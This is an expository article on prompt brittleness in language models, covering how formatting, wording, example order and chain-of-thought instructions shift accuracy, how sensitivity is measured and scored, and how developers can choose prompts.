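# Prompt brittleness: how wording and format change what language models answer

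## What prompt brittleness is and why it happens

Prompt brittleness is the tendency of a large language model to give different, and sometimes worse, answers when its prompt changes in ways that leave the task the same. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers: instructions, any examples, and the question itself. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, list pairs of prompts that show how small the change can be. For one classification task they laid out each item in two ways, with braces marking the slots for the text:

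- `COMMENT: {} ANSWER: {}`
- `comment: {} answer: {}`

Accuracy was 61.4% with the capitalised version and 71.4% with the lower-case version. In another task, deleting only the space after each separator, so that `input:: {}` became `input::{}`, raised accuracy from 41.8% to 61.6%. A reader would see the same task in both versions of each prompt. With LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, accuracy differed by as much as 76 percentage points between equivalent layouts.

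### From prompt to answer

A language model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and spaces, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these lists in turn, and the update at each position can draw only on that token and the ones before it. The list at a given position and layer is called a hidden state. The model uses the hidden state at the last position to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Every token in the prompt enters the calculation, including punctuation such as colons.

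Prompt brittleness, also called prompt sensitivity, is how much a model's answers or scores change across equivalent prompts, meaning prompts that set the same task and have the same correct answer. Equivalent prompts may differ in wording or in format (separators, spacing, capitals, the labels on answer options). Many prompts contain few-shot examples, which are solved examples that show the model the task. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, or shows it examples that do so.

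Answers can also differ when the prompt stays the same. The software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Setting it to zero does not always remove the variation. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) cites evidence that services such as ChatGPT still vary at that setting. This variation is separate from prompt sensitivity, but a comparison that runs each prompt only once cannot distinguish the two.

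### The position in 2023

Kaddour, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models*, listed prompt brittleness as one of sixteen open challenges. They divide a prompt into syntax (length, blanks, the order of examples) and semantics (wording, instructions, the choice of examples), and say both can strongly affect the output. Their short definition mentions only syntax, saying that variations in it, "often occurring in ways unintuitive to humans", can change the output dramatically. Their division is close to the one between format and wording but not identical, since the order of examples is neither layout nor word choice.

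They also compare the model to a fuzzy database and the prompt to a query, where a slightly different query can naturally return something very different. This makes sensitivity look less strange, but it does little to explain why a space should matter, because a database's designer decides which parts of a query count and nobody made that decision for a language model.

In July 2023, they wrote that prompt design relied on experiment, with little theory to explain why one phrasing should work better than another. They said robustness to a prompt's style and format "remains unsolved", which left practitioners to design prompts ad hoc. Their judgement was about the models of that date, and most of the work on causes came afterwards.

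### Layout as evidence about what comes next

The simplest explanation for prompt brittleness is that a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, where layout is informative. Lettered options suggest an exam, and a line reading "Answer:" beneath them suggests that a letter comes next. A model that ignored such cues would predict worse, so training strengthens its use of features that a user regards as decoration. The training objective doesn't indicate which of these features are irrelevant to the task.

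Few-shot examples seem to work partly in this way. Kaddour and colleagues describe experiments by Min and colleagues in which randomly changing the examples' labels, so that many were wrong, barely hurt performance, but removing the examples hurt it a lot. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly show which labels are possible and what the inputs look like.

There is also direct evidence that a model's internal state still reflects the prompt's format when the answer begins. Sclar and colleagues took the last hidden state that LLaMA-2-7B computed before the first token of its answer, and trained a classifier to identify which of ten formats the prompt had used. After they compressed the state from 4,096 numbers to 100, the classifier was still right at least 98% of the time on all 31 tasks. They then compressed it to two numbers. The more easily the classifier could separate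 the formats using those two numbers, the more the model's accuracy tended to vary between formats. The correlation was moderate, at 0.42 for prompts with one example and 0.56 for prompts with five, which leaves well over half of the variation unaccounted for.

In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) ran the same questions through 12 templates, meaning the fixed text around a question, and measured how much of the variation in the next token's logit was explained by the template and how much by the question. The template explained more in nine of eleven small open models. However, some templates end with "Answer:" or ask for a reply of A, B, C or D, while others stop after the last option. A model given one of the latter may well begin with a word such as "The", which lowers the probability of every letter without changing which option the model would go on to choose.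 The result is therefore good evidence that layout governs what kind of text comes next, but weaker evidence that it governs which answer the model gives.

### Surface form and stored knowledge

Layout and phrasing would do less damage if models stored facts independently of how they are worded. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to separate true from false statements in four datasets using only the model's hidden states. Another method used the probabilities the model gave to "true" and "false". They then altered the statements with typos, stray punctuation, translation into French and Spanish, and the inverted word order of the Star Wars character Yoda. They trained new probes on each altered set, so that a failure would reflect the model's states and not a mismatch between the probe's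 training data and the altered statements. They used perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to a text's tokens, to gauge how unfamiliar each statement was.

On simple statements, with Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods started at 0.96 or better on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Scores fell as perplexity rose, and did so across datasets and model families. The slope was almost flat for Gemma-3 4B and steepest for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model tested, although larger models did slightly better under the method based on the model's own probabilities. Separation fell about as fast on questions that the model had answered correctly in an ordinary test as on the full set, so a correct answer to the standard phrasing is not evidence that the underlying knowledge is robust.

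Some of their results do not fit the idea of surface similarity well. Translation hurt separation more than the other changes did, yet it did not measurably raise perplexity, and the topics with the most familiar text were not the most robust. Resemblance to the training data, at least as measured by perplexity, therefore cannot be the whole cause. Typos and Yoda's word order are also more severe changes than a different separator. Haller and colleagues think brittle knowledge likely plays a key role in brittle test scores, but they do not rule out other factors.

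### A bound on the difference between two prompts

Liu and Chu ask, more narrowly, how much the probability of the same next token can differ between two equivalent prompts. They treat the part of the model after some layer as a smooth function. It takes the hidden state h at that layer and outputs log p, the logarithm of the token's probability. The token is usually the letter of the correct answer. The two prompts produce hidden states h₀ and h₁, which differ by Δh = h₁ − h₀.

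A Taylor expansion approximates a smooth function near a known point from its value and its slopes at that point. Keeping only the first-order term gives:

log p(h₁) − log p(h₀) ≈ g · Δh

Here g is the gradient at h₀, a list of slopes that records how fast log p changes as each number in the hidden state changes. The dot means: multiply each slope by the matching entry of Δh and add up the results. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, such a sum can never be larger in size than the length of one list times the length of the other. To the accuracy of the approximation, then:

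|log p(h₁) − log p(h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖

A model turns each prompt into an internal state and computes the probability of an answer from that state. The probabilities for two prompts can differ by at most the distance between their states times the maximum steepness of the function that computes the probability. If the model mapped equivalent prompts to nearly the same state, this limit would be close to zero and the two probabilities would be nearly equal.

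Liu and Chu found that the internal states for equivalent prompts move apart in the language models they measured. In Llama3.2-3B, on a set of school science questions, the distance ‖Δh‖ grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but too little to compensate, and the bound rose with depth in all eleven models. An image classifier they trained for comparison brought pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models spread equivalent prompts apart and so have to learn each phrasing more or less separately.

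They also compared kinds of edits. In most cases, typos moved the hidden state furthest, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. They attribute this to tokenization, because a typo breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces while a paraphrase leaves most tokens intact. The paper contradicts itself on another comparison. In the main text, shifting tokens out of position matters more than swapping in synonyms, but in an appendix the order is reversed for every model.

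To test cause and effect, the researchers overwrote one prompt's hidden state with the other's partway through the model, then let the model continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log probability between the prompts was originally 2.49, or a factor of about twelve in probability. Overwriting the state a quarter of the way through the model reduced the difference to 1.66, halfway to 1.06, and three quarters of the way to 0.73, a factor of about two. The difference shrank for every model and dataset. However, the replacement state came from the same prompt used for comparison, so some convergence was to be expected under almost any theory.

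The account has larger gaps too. A high upper bound allows a large difference but doesn't guarantee one, so the bound can't be used to predict which of two formats will do better or whether an answer will flip. The approximation is also most reliable when Δh is small, but the trouble is supposed to arise when Δh is large. The comparison with the image classifier is uneven as well: those distances are between vectors scaled to length one, which can never be more than 2 apart, whereas a distance of 70 is only possible between unscaled vectors and may partly reflect vectors growing longer with depth. Finally, the experiments cover only a single next token in models of up to 4 billion parameters. Liu and Chu leave for later work the question of how differences build up or cancel over a long written answer.

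### When a changed answer is an error

Survey researchers have documented for decades that people also answer differently when a question is reworded. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) draws the parallel with models that label texts. Restructuring the clauses of one labelling prompt without changing its meaning shifted the results by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to other phrasings. Substituting synonyms shifted them by 3 points, which was not statistically significant.

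Li and colleagues compared people and models directly by giving both the same altered instructions. Five open models labelled texts for offensiveness, politeness, irony and emotion, 100 times for each text and prompt. The researchers expected people to ignore some alterations, such as typos, capitals, synonyms or a new order of labels, and expected others to matter, such as a different set of labels, added definitions or a request to be careful. They measured how far each alteration moved the distribution of answers from the base prompt's distribution, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For offensiveness, the models' average divergence was 0.06 to 0.12 for alterations people were expected to ignore and 0.19 to 0.32 for those expected to matter.

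For the human half, they recruited American annotators online for two of the tasks, offensiveness and emotion. Ten people labelled each text under each of ten prompts, and nobody saw more than one version of a task's prompt. The divergences averaged 0.32 for people and 0.22 for the models, but most of the human figure is probably noise from having only ten answers per text, with the wording of the instruction adding little. The spread of the figures suggests this, since the standard deviation was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for the models. Even replacing "or" with "and" in the list of offensiveness labels gave a divergence of 0.31 for people, against 0.03 to 0.10 for the models.

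In significance tests on the pooled human answers, people's answers on offensiveness shifted with new labels, added definitions, a request for a confidence score, and reversed label order. On emotion, they shifted with new labels, typos in the labels, and a request to be careful. Li and colleagues report that typos and reversed labels affect people less than models. That comparison is fair, but each change did shift people's answers in one of the two tasks. Eighteen tests at the 5% level should produce about one false positive, and the result for reversed labels is among the weaker ones.

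Whether a shift counts as an error depends first on whether the question has a correct answer. If it is a sum, or a multiple-choice question with one right option, two different answers to equivalent prompts cannot both be right, even if people might make the same mistake. With offensiveness ratings, some shifts are reasonable. Replacing five verbal labels with a scale from 1 to 7 asks a somewhat different question, so a careful annotator's answers should change. Reversing the order of the labels should not change the ratings, because a text does not become more offensive when "very offensive" comes first in the list. People's ratings may have shifted too, which makes the models' behaviour less peculiar but does not make it right.

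Stable answers can mislead too. Webson, Loo and colleagues, in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, found that people reliably ignore irrelevant instructions and perform the underlying task. Models often do well under such instructions too, which some researchers had taken as a sign that they process prompts differently from humans. The request to be careful, by contrast, shifted people's emotion labels but barely changed the models', with divergences of 0.04 to 0.09. Someone who adds that request to a prompt presumably wants it to have an effect, so a low sensitivity score would make the model's failure to respond look like robustness.

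## How to measure a model's sensitivity to its prompt

To measure prompt sensitivity, a researcher runs the same questions through several equivalent prompts and compares the results. The work has five steps:

1. Build a set of equivalent prompts.
2. Check that each question still has the same correct answer under every prompt.
3. Repeat the runs, to separate the effect of the prompt from run-to-run variation, meaning differences between answers to the identical prompt.
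4. Choose a method for scoring answers as right or wrong.
5. Report the range of scores across prompts instead of a single score.

A mistake at any step can make a steady model look brittle or a brittle model look steady.

### Building and checking the prompts

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a strict rule for treating prompts as equivalent. They should have the same task, question content, answer format, amount of reasoning requested and scoring method. A prompt that asks for step-by-step working and one that asks for a single letter break this rule, so a gap between their scores is poor evidence of brittleness.

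Researchers usually produce the variants with a program that edits the text or a language model that paraphrases it, and either method can damage a question. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) accept an edit only if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to reach it. They had GPT-5 check 2,400 questions altered by typos, deleted function words, and merged or split words, and 99.8% passed. The five failures occurred where the logic depended on small words or symbols, such as when an edit broke up "greater than" or removed "of" from between two quantities. All five came from two benchmarks and two kinds of edit, so checking each combination of benchmark and edit separately is safer than relying on an overall pass rate.

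### FormatSpread

FormatSpread, the tool that Sclar and colleagues built in 2023, avoids most of this checking because it changes only the layout. It generates formats from a grammar, a set of rules for assembling a prompt from parts. The basic part is a field, made of a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the text. Other rules join the fields and label answer options with letters, digits or Roman numerals. For example, the grammar can produce `Passage: {} || Answer: {}`.

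Two formats count as equivalent if they are built from the same grammar rules and their descriptors use the same words, apart from capitalization. Extra restrictions exclude layouts people would be unlikely to write. Sclar and colleagues also kept the few-shot examples and their order fixed, so that only the format varied.

"Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design" defines spread as the highest accuracy minus the lowest across a set of equivalent formats. On 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with 10 randomly sampled formats each, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B.

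Ten formats give only a lower bound, since testing more can widen the spread but never narrow it. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 to 20 formats would add at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. But testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 answers per task. FormatSpread reduces the cost with Thompson sampling, which works as follows:

- For each format, the program keeps a probability distribution over its true accuracy. The distribution starts wide and narrows as results come in.
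- In each round, the program draws one random value from every distribution and picks the format with the highest draw.
- It tests that format on a small batch of new questions and updates the distribution with the number of right and wrong answers.
- After spending half the budget on finding the best format, it looks for the worst one by picking the lowest draw instead, and keeps all the earlier results.

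Promising formats get most of the tests, but formats with few results are still tested occasionally. With 320 formats and a budget of 51,200 answers, this method estimated the spread to within 1 point of its true value. Dividing the budget equally among formats came within 4 points.

A program that tried to improve a format one small edit at a time would probably do badly. Sclar and colleagues tested chains of three formats, each one edit away from the last. Accuracy rose with both edits or fell with both in only about a third of the chains, which is the share expected if the three accuracies were in random order.

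The larger search found larger spreads, with a median of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6 for LLaMA-2-70B across 320 formats. GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2, and testing it cost under $10 per task on average. The two models' figures are not directly comparable because the researchers scored them by different methods. The 17.1 median is also not comparable with the earlier 7.5, which came from far fewer formats.

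The choice of format also affected which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one format, the other model led by at least 2 points under another format about 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant. A significant result under a single format therefore gives little assurance that the ranking will hold under another. Using the same format for both models doesn't solve this, because a format that suits one model may not suit the other.

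ICLR Blogposts' *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models* points out that spread depends on the worst prompt found, which may be one that nobody would use. Restricting prompts to plausible layouts only partly solves this problem, since a plausible layout can still be rare.

### Changes that cancel out

Spread compares average scores, so it misses changes that cancel out. Suppose a model answers four questions under prompts A and B, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

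| Question | Prompt A | Prompt B | Average | Variance within the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| All four | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.125 on average |

Both prompts score 50% and the spread is 0, yet half the questions change from right to wrong or back. A standard identity, the law of total variance, makes the changes visible:

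Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question across prompts

Y is the mark for a single answer. The eight marks average 0.5 and each lies 0.5 away from that average, so the total variance is 0.5², or 0.25. The question averages are 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and their variance is 0.125. The other 0.125 is the average variance within a question. Dividing this within-question variance by the total gives the prompt share of variance, 50%. Brittlebench uses this ratio as its brittleness score.

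The prompt share can mislead when the total variance is small. Suppose a model gets 98 of 100 questions right under both prompts, one right only under A and one right only under B. The total variance is 0.0099 and the within-question variance is 0.005, so the prompt share is again about 50%, although the result changed on only 2% of the questions. It is better to report the within-question variance alongside the share.

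The within-question variance also helps in interpreting a spread. Suppose ten formats are equally good on average, and each answer flips independently with an average within-question variance of 0.125. Chance alone would produce a spread of about 11 points on a test of 100 questions and about 3.4 points on a test of 1,000. A large spread on a small test may therefore reflect many unstable answers even if no format is better than the others.

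### Separating the prompt from chance

If each prompt runs only once, the within-question part also contains run-to-run variation, so the share attributed to prompts is an upper bound. Romanou and colleagues divide the variation into three parts: differences between questions, systematic differences between prompts on the same question, and differences between runs of the same prompt on the same question.

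A model's answers to the same prompt can vary between runs even at temperature zero, as ICLR Blogposts explains. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. On a shared server, the calculation for one request can also depend on how many other requests are in the same batch. Software can prevent this, but it slows processing. In one test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some optimisation.

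Temperature zero can also exaggerate the effect of a prompt. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 51% under one prompt and 49% under another, and gives the rest to a single wrong answer. At temperature zero, the answer flips from right to wrong, but over many random draws, accuracy differs by only 2 points.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) separates run-to-run variation from variation due to wording with fairly few runs. It runs one prompt with ten random seeds, then runs 30 different wordings at temperature zero, and calculates a standard deviation for each set. If a model gives fewer than two valid answers, for example because it refuses, the study leaves the run-to-run figure undefined so that refusals are not mistaken for perfect stability. The drawback is that the two standard deviations come from different temperature settings. A more informative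 design runs every prompt several times on every question, at the temperature the application will use. The researcher averages the runs for each question and prompt before comparing prompts. With five runs, these averages still contain a fifth of the run-to-run variance, which the researcher can estimate and subtract.

Repeated runs also help researchers detect smaller differences. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models score around 50% and a researcher treats their scores as independent, the scores must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, because both face the same easy and hard problems. Averaging over repeated runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4 points. The same reasoning applies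 to two prompts tested on the same questions.

A model can give the same answer every time a prompt is repeated and still change its answer when the prompt is reworded. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of 127 genes with borderline statistical results and asked for the 20 most likely to be true findings. Each model returned the same list in all ten runs at temperature zero. Riasat then compared the lists from two wordings of the request using the Jaccard index, which is the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index was 0.74 for GPT-5.2 (17 of 20 genes shared), 0.08 for Gemini 3 (3 shared) and 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 (all 20 shared).

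The two wordings are not strictly equivalent, however. One is an instruction to weigh both the size of a gene's effect and the statistical evidence, and the other is to rank mainly by effect size, using the evidence only to break ties or near-ties. A careful analyst might well produce two different lists, so Gemini 3's change is not necessarily an error, and Claude's identical lists may mean that it ignored the new instruction. The experiment shows that a model can be perfectly repeatable and still respond strongly to wording, but it can't show how much of that response was unwarranted.

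### Scoring the answers

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much reported prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring and not from the models. In one common method, likelihood scoring (also called probability ranking), the model writes nothing, and the software counts the listed option to which the model gives the highest probability as the model's answer. Other methods compare text the model writes with the expected answer. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the usual scoring program counts overlapping words, so "Fifty years" gets half marks when the reference answer is "50 years".

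Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. Where a conventional scoring method existed, they compared it with a judge model, a language model that decides whether an answer means the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates fell from 0.28 with likelihood scoring to 0.005 with the judge. Among four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the models rank in the same order under every template.

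The effect also appeared in an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, for which the standard deviation fell from 0.14 to 0.02. Stability was also possible without a judge model. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the conventional program recognised equivalent expressions, and its rankings were about as consistent as the judge's.

Under likelihood scoring, Gemma-2's lowest score on ARC-Challenge was 0.25, the same as guessing among four options. With the judge, its average accuracy was 0.90. This is strong evidence that bad scoring can create a large false spread in results.

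The study by Hua and colleagues is weaker evidence that the answers themselves are stable. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the rank correlation for the same four open models was only 0.50 with the judge. Hua and colleagues also had three students mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, under all 12 templates. The model was either right under every template or wrong under every template on 73% of questions overall, but on only 52% of GPQA questions. At least one template therefore changed the result on nearly half of the GPQA questions, although Hua and colleagues take the findings as a sign that templates have minimal impact.

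We can estimate the prompt share from the Fleiss' kappa they report, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. For right-or-wrong marks under 12 templates, the prompt share equals 11/12 × (1 − kappa). The share is about 30% on GPQA, where kappa is 0.67, and about 17% for all six benchmarks combined, where kappa is 0.81. Some of this may be run-to-run variation, but good scoring clearly did not bring the share close to zero. Average scores can be steady while many individual answers change, as in the four-question example.

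In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) tested eight open models on 52 tasks with 10 prompt formats each. For every model, scores varied less across formats with likelihood scoring than with exact matching of generated text. For Gemma 2 9B, the average standard deviation across formats was about 1.5 points with likelihood scoring and 16 with exact matching. Sclar and colleagues had seen the same pattern. A single formatting edit moved accuracy by at least 5 points in 24% of cases with matching and 11% with likelihood scoring.

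The studies' rankings of scoring methods are compatible because they compared likelihood scoring with different methods. A judge model could be the most stable, followed by likelihood scoring and then exact matching. That doesn't explain why likelihood scoring was so much less stable for Hua and colleagues, whose figure for a Gemma-2 model of the same size was 28 points.

The most likely explanation is a difference in the prompts. Seleznyov and colleagues put two solved examples before each question, in the same format as the question, which showed the model what form its answer should take. The multiple-choice templates of Hua and colleagues had no solved examples and asked for different kinds of reply. One asked for a sentence beginning "I have chosen option", while another ended with "Response:". A model given the first template is likely to begin with "I", so the probabilities of the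 option labels are a poor guide to its choice, as with some of Liu and Chu's templates. These templates are not equivalent by Messing's rule, because the answer format varies. Neither study tested this explanation. A direct test would run the same templates with and without solved examples and apply all three scoring methods.

The right scoring method depends on how people will use the model. If a person will read the answer, a judge model usually comes closest to measuring what matters. If another program must extract the answer, exact matching is appropriate, because a correct answer in the wrong form would also fail in practice. Likelihood scoring suits software that uses the option probabilities directly, but many commercial services do not provide them.

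A judge model can also add variation. Messing examined a safety benchmark in which three judge models decided whether responses were acceptable. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated score, while prompt wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5%. Judging is easier when there is a known correct answer to compare against. Hua and colleagues got almost the same results from two different judges on ARC-Challenge, and their main judge agreed closely with the students on most benchmarks, though less well on NarrativeQA.

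### Reporting the result

A useful report gives the number of prompts, how the researcher chose them, the number of runs, and the scoring method. It also gives the average, lowest and highest scores, the within-question variance, and the prompt share. The one exception Sclar and colleagues accept is that someone building a product around a single format can reasonably test only that format. Comparing models requires testing each one on a range of formats.

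When the budget is limited, the researcher must divide it among questions, prompts and repeats. Messing's formula shows the trade-off. For one model at one temperature, with no judge, a simplified version is:

variance of the average score = Q/N + P/V + I/(N × V) + R/(N × V × K)

N is the number of questions, V the number of prompts and K the number of runs. Q measures how much questions differ in difficulty, and P how much prompts differ in overall quality. I measures how much a prompt helps on some questions and hurts on others, and R is run-to-run variance. In the four-question example, P is zero and I accounts for all the disagreement between prompts.

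Adding questions reduces every term except P/V. A score from thousands of questions and one prompt can therefore have a very narrow margin of error even though another prompt would change it.

P is not always large. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Messing found accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3% across four prompts. Differences between questions explained about 80% of the variance in the average score, and the prompt terms only 2.7%. That 2.7% differs from the earlier prompt share because it describes an average, where opposite changes in single answers cancel out. The best plan was to use all the available questions first and then add prompts. Asking each question three times with one prompt produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error. Repeats are worthwhile for separating the effect of a prompt from chance, or for comparing two models question by question, but here they did little to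 make a single average more precise.

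## How to choose a prompt: examples, reasoning instructions and automatic search

Developers choosing a prompt for a language model have to decide whether to include solved examples, how to order them, and whether to ask for step-by-step reasoning. They can also use a program to search for better wording if they have enough labelled questions to score each version.

### The order of the examples

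Four examples can appear in a prompt in 24 different orders (4 × 3 × 2 × 1). In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tried all 24 with several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. When the task was to label sentences as positive or negative, some orders gave over 85% accuracy, comparable to a model trained on the full dataset, while others gave about 50%, the same as guessing. Order had little effect on the largest GPT-3's accuracy on this task, but it still mattered when the model had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones.

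Good orders did not carry over from one model to another. One order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next size down. When Lu and colleagues ranked the 24 orders by accuracy for two sizes of GPT-3, the correlation between the rankings was only 0.05.

They also looked for a way to pick an order without any labelled data beyond the four examples. Most of the bad orders made the model give nearly every sentence the same label, so they searched for orders that avoided this:

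1. Give the model each of the 24 prompts and let it continue the text, so that it writes new examples in the same style.
2. Pool the new sentences and discard their labels, which may be wrong.
3. Have the model label the pooled sentences under each order, and record the share p of answers that each label receives.
4. Rank the orders by entropy, −Σ p log p, which is highest when the model uses all labels equally often.

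With two labels, an even split has an entropy of 0.69 and a 95% to 5% split has an entropy of 0.20. On the sentiment task, the largest GPT-2 averaged 66.8% accuracy across all orders and 81.8% across those with high entropy. The method assumes that the true labels are roughly balanced, and an order that made the model guess at random would also rank highly. If a few hundred labelled questions are available, measuring accuracy on them directly is better.

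More recent models show smaller effects. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of reordering examples and of choosing different ones. For each model and dataset, they drew 10 sets of examples, sorted each set by a fixed rule so that orders were comparable across sets, and applied the same 10 rearrangements to each. They tested all 100 prompts on 500 questions. Changing the order gave an average standard deviation of 1.97 percentage points, and changing the examples gave 2.25. The study covered open models of up to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5 Nano, the smallest GPT-5. For GPT-5 Nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples.

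Some of this variation is probably chance. If answers flip at random at the rate assumed earlier for ten equally good formats, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 1.6 points on 500 questions. But some orders do seem better for a given dataset. Li and colleagues picked the best of 128 orders using a separate set of labelled questions. The chosen order reached about 99% of the best possible test accuracy on classification tasks and over 95% on tasks with free-form answers. Those percentages are less impressive than they sound, since an accuracy of 76% is already 95% of 80%, but the average order was clearly worse. About 250 labelled questions were enough to choose the order. However, the best order for one set of mathematics problems was no better than average on another.

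### Whether to include examples at all

A reasoning model is trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers, without being asked to. Examples can make such a model less accurate. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five open reasoning models with what should have been ideal examples. For each question, they retrieved similar problems with full solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. Accuracy fell for every model, and it fell further as they added examples. On AIME 2025, a competition for high-school students, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. The losses on GPQA's graduate-level science questions were smaller, at 4 to 8 points with three examples.

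Sometimes the models copied steps from an example that only looked similar to the new question. One example asked for the digits 1 to 8 to be arranged into two numbers as close together as possible, and its solution used groups of digits that add up to about 18. The model then wrongly used 18 in a question about divisibility by 22. In other cases a model failed to use a method from the example that would have worked. Wang and colleagues had more success when the model first compared the example with the new question, wrote down which methods applied, and then solved the question without the example in view. With this procedure, GPT-4.1's score on AIME rose from 34% to 48%.

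*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion. In 72% of its comparisons, reasoning models did better with worked examples or an instruction to think step by step than with the question alone. However, the models did remarkably badly with the question alone. A 32-billion-parameter model solved 10% of the AIME 2024 problems without examples and 43.3% with five. Without examples, many responses contained fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning, and others contained hundreds of self-corrections. The examples probably helped by getting the model to reason normally, so they would not help a model that already does. Even in this study, one example worked better than several.

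The style of the examples also affects accuracy. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three small models from 2024 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Mathstral, a model tuned for mathematics, scored 83.8% with no examples and at most 74.2% with human-written solutions. With its own solutions as examples, it scored up to 83.6% under the same plain prompt, so most of the harm came from the human style of the solutions rather than from having examples. Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model, rose from 67.3% without examples to about 80% with human-written ones.

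The paper overstates the harm to the third model, Qwen2.5. It says that human-written examples lowered accuracy from 88.6% to at best 83.4%, but its results table includes a score of 87.6% with four such examples. That higher score was obtained by asking the model to restate its final answer, instead of searching the response for a fixed pattern.

Examples remain useful when they give the model information it lacks. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested this on an artificial task in which the model must work out how words connect in a hidden network and predict a word two steps away. With reasoning set to low or off and responses limited to 16 tokens, GPT-6.1-Terra's accuracy rose above 80% when it was given 32 examples. A model may also lack information about an unusual labelling rule or output format, so a prompt writer who uses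 one should compare prompts with no examples, one example and several on labelled questions. For ordinary mathematics with a reasoning model, it is better to start without examples.

### Asking for step-by-step reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting began in 2022, when Wei and colleagues put worked solutions in the prompt. Kojima and colleagues then found that just adding "Let's think step by step" also helped. The method works because the model can write down an intermediate result and use it in later steps.

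Reasoning that comes after an answer cannot improve it. In an example from Pushkin and colleagues, someone has 10 litres of orange drink that is two-thirds water, spills one litre, and adds the rest to 15 litres of pineapple drink that is three-fifths water. The question is how much water the mixture contains. Mathstral calculated that the remaining orange drink contained 6 litres of water and the pineapple drink 9, then correctly answered 15. Llama 3.1 answered "16 liters" before calculating. It reached 15 along the way but still ended with a wrong answer.

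Self-consistency extends chain-of-thought prompting by sampling several solutions to the same question at a temperature above zero and returning the most common final answer. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving a question on each try, and all its wrong tries give the same answer. A majority of five independent tries is then right about 68% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the majority is right only about 32% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy on questions where a wrong answer is the most common one. Five tries also use about five times as much compute as one.

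Reasoning instructions help most with calculation and logic. *To CoT or not to CoT?* combined results from over 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, and found much smaller gains on other kinds of task. On the MMLU exam, answering directly was almost as accurate as reasoning first, except where the question or response contained an equals sign. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* found that reasoning lowered accuracy on some tasks where people also do worse if they think in words, such as recognising images and learning categories that have exceptions.

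Telling a model to think step by step adds little when it already writes out its steps. In the tests by Pushkin and colleagues, "Let's think step by step" raised Llama's accuracy by 14 points, but Mathstral's and Qwen's by only about 2. Salah and Muneer (2026) report in *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* that Meincke and colleagues at the Wharton School found minimal benefit for reasoning models.

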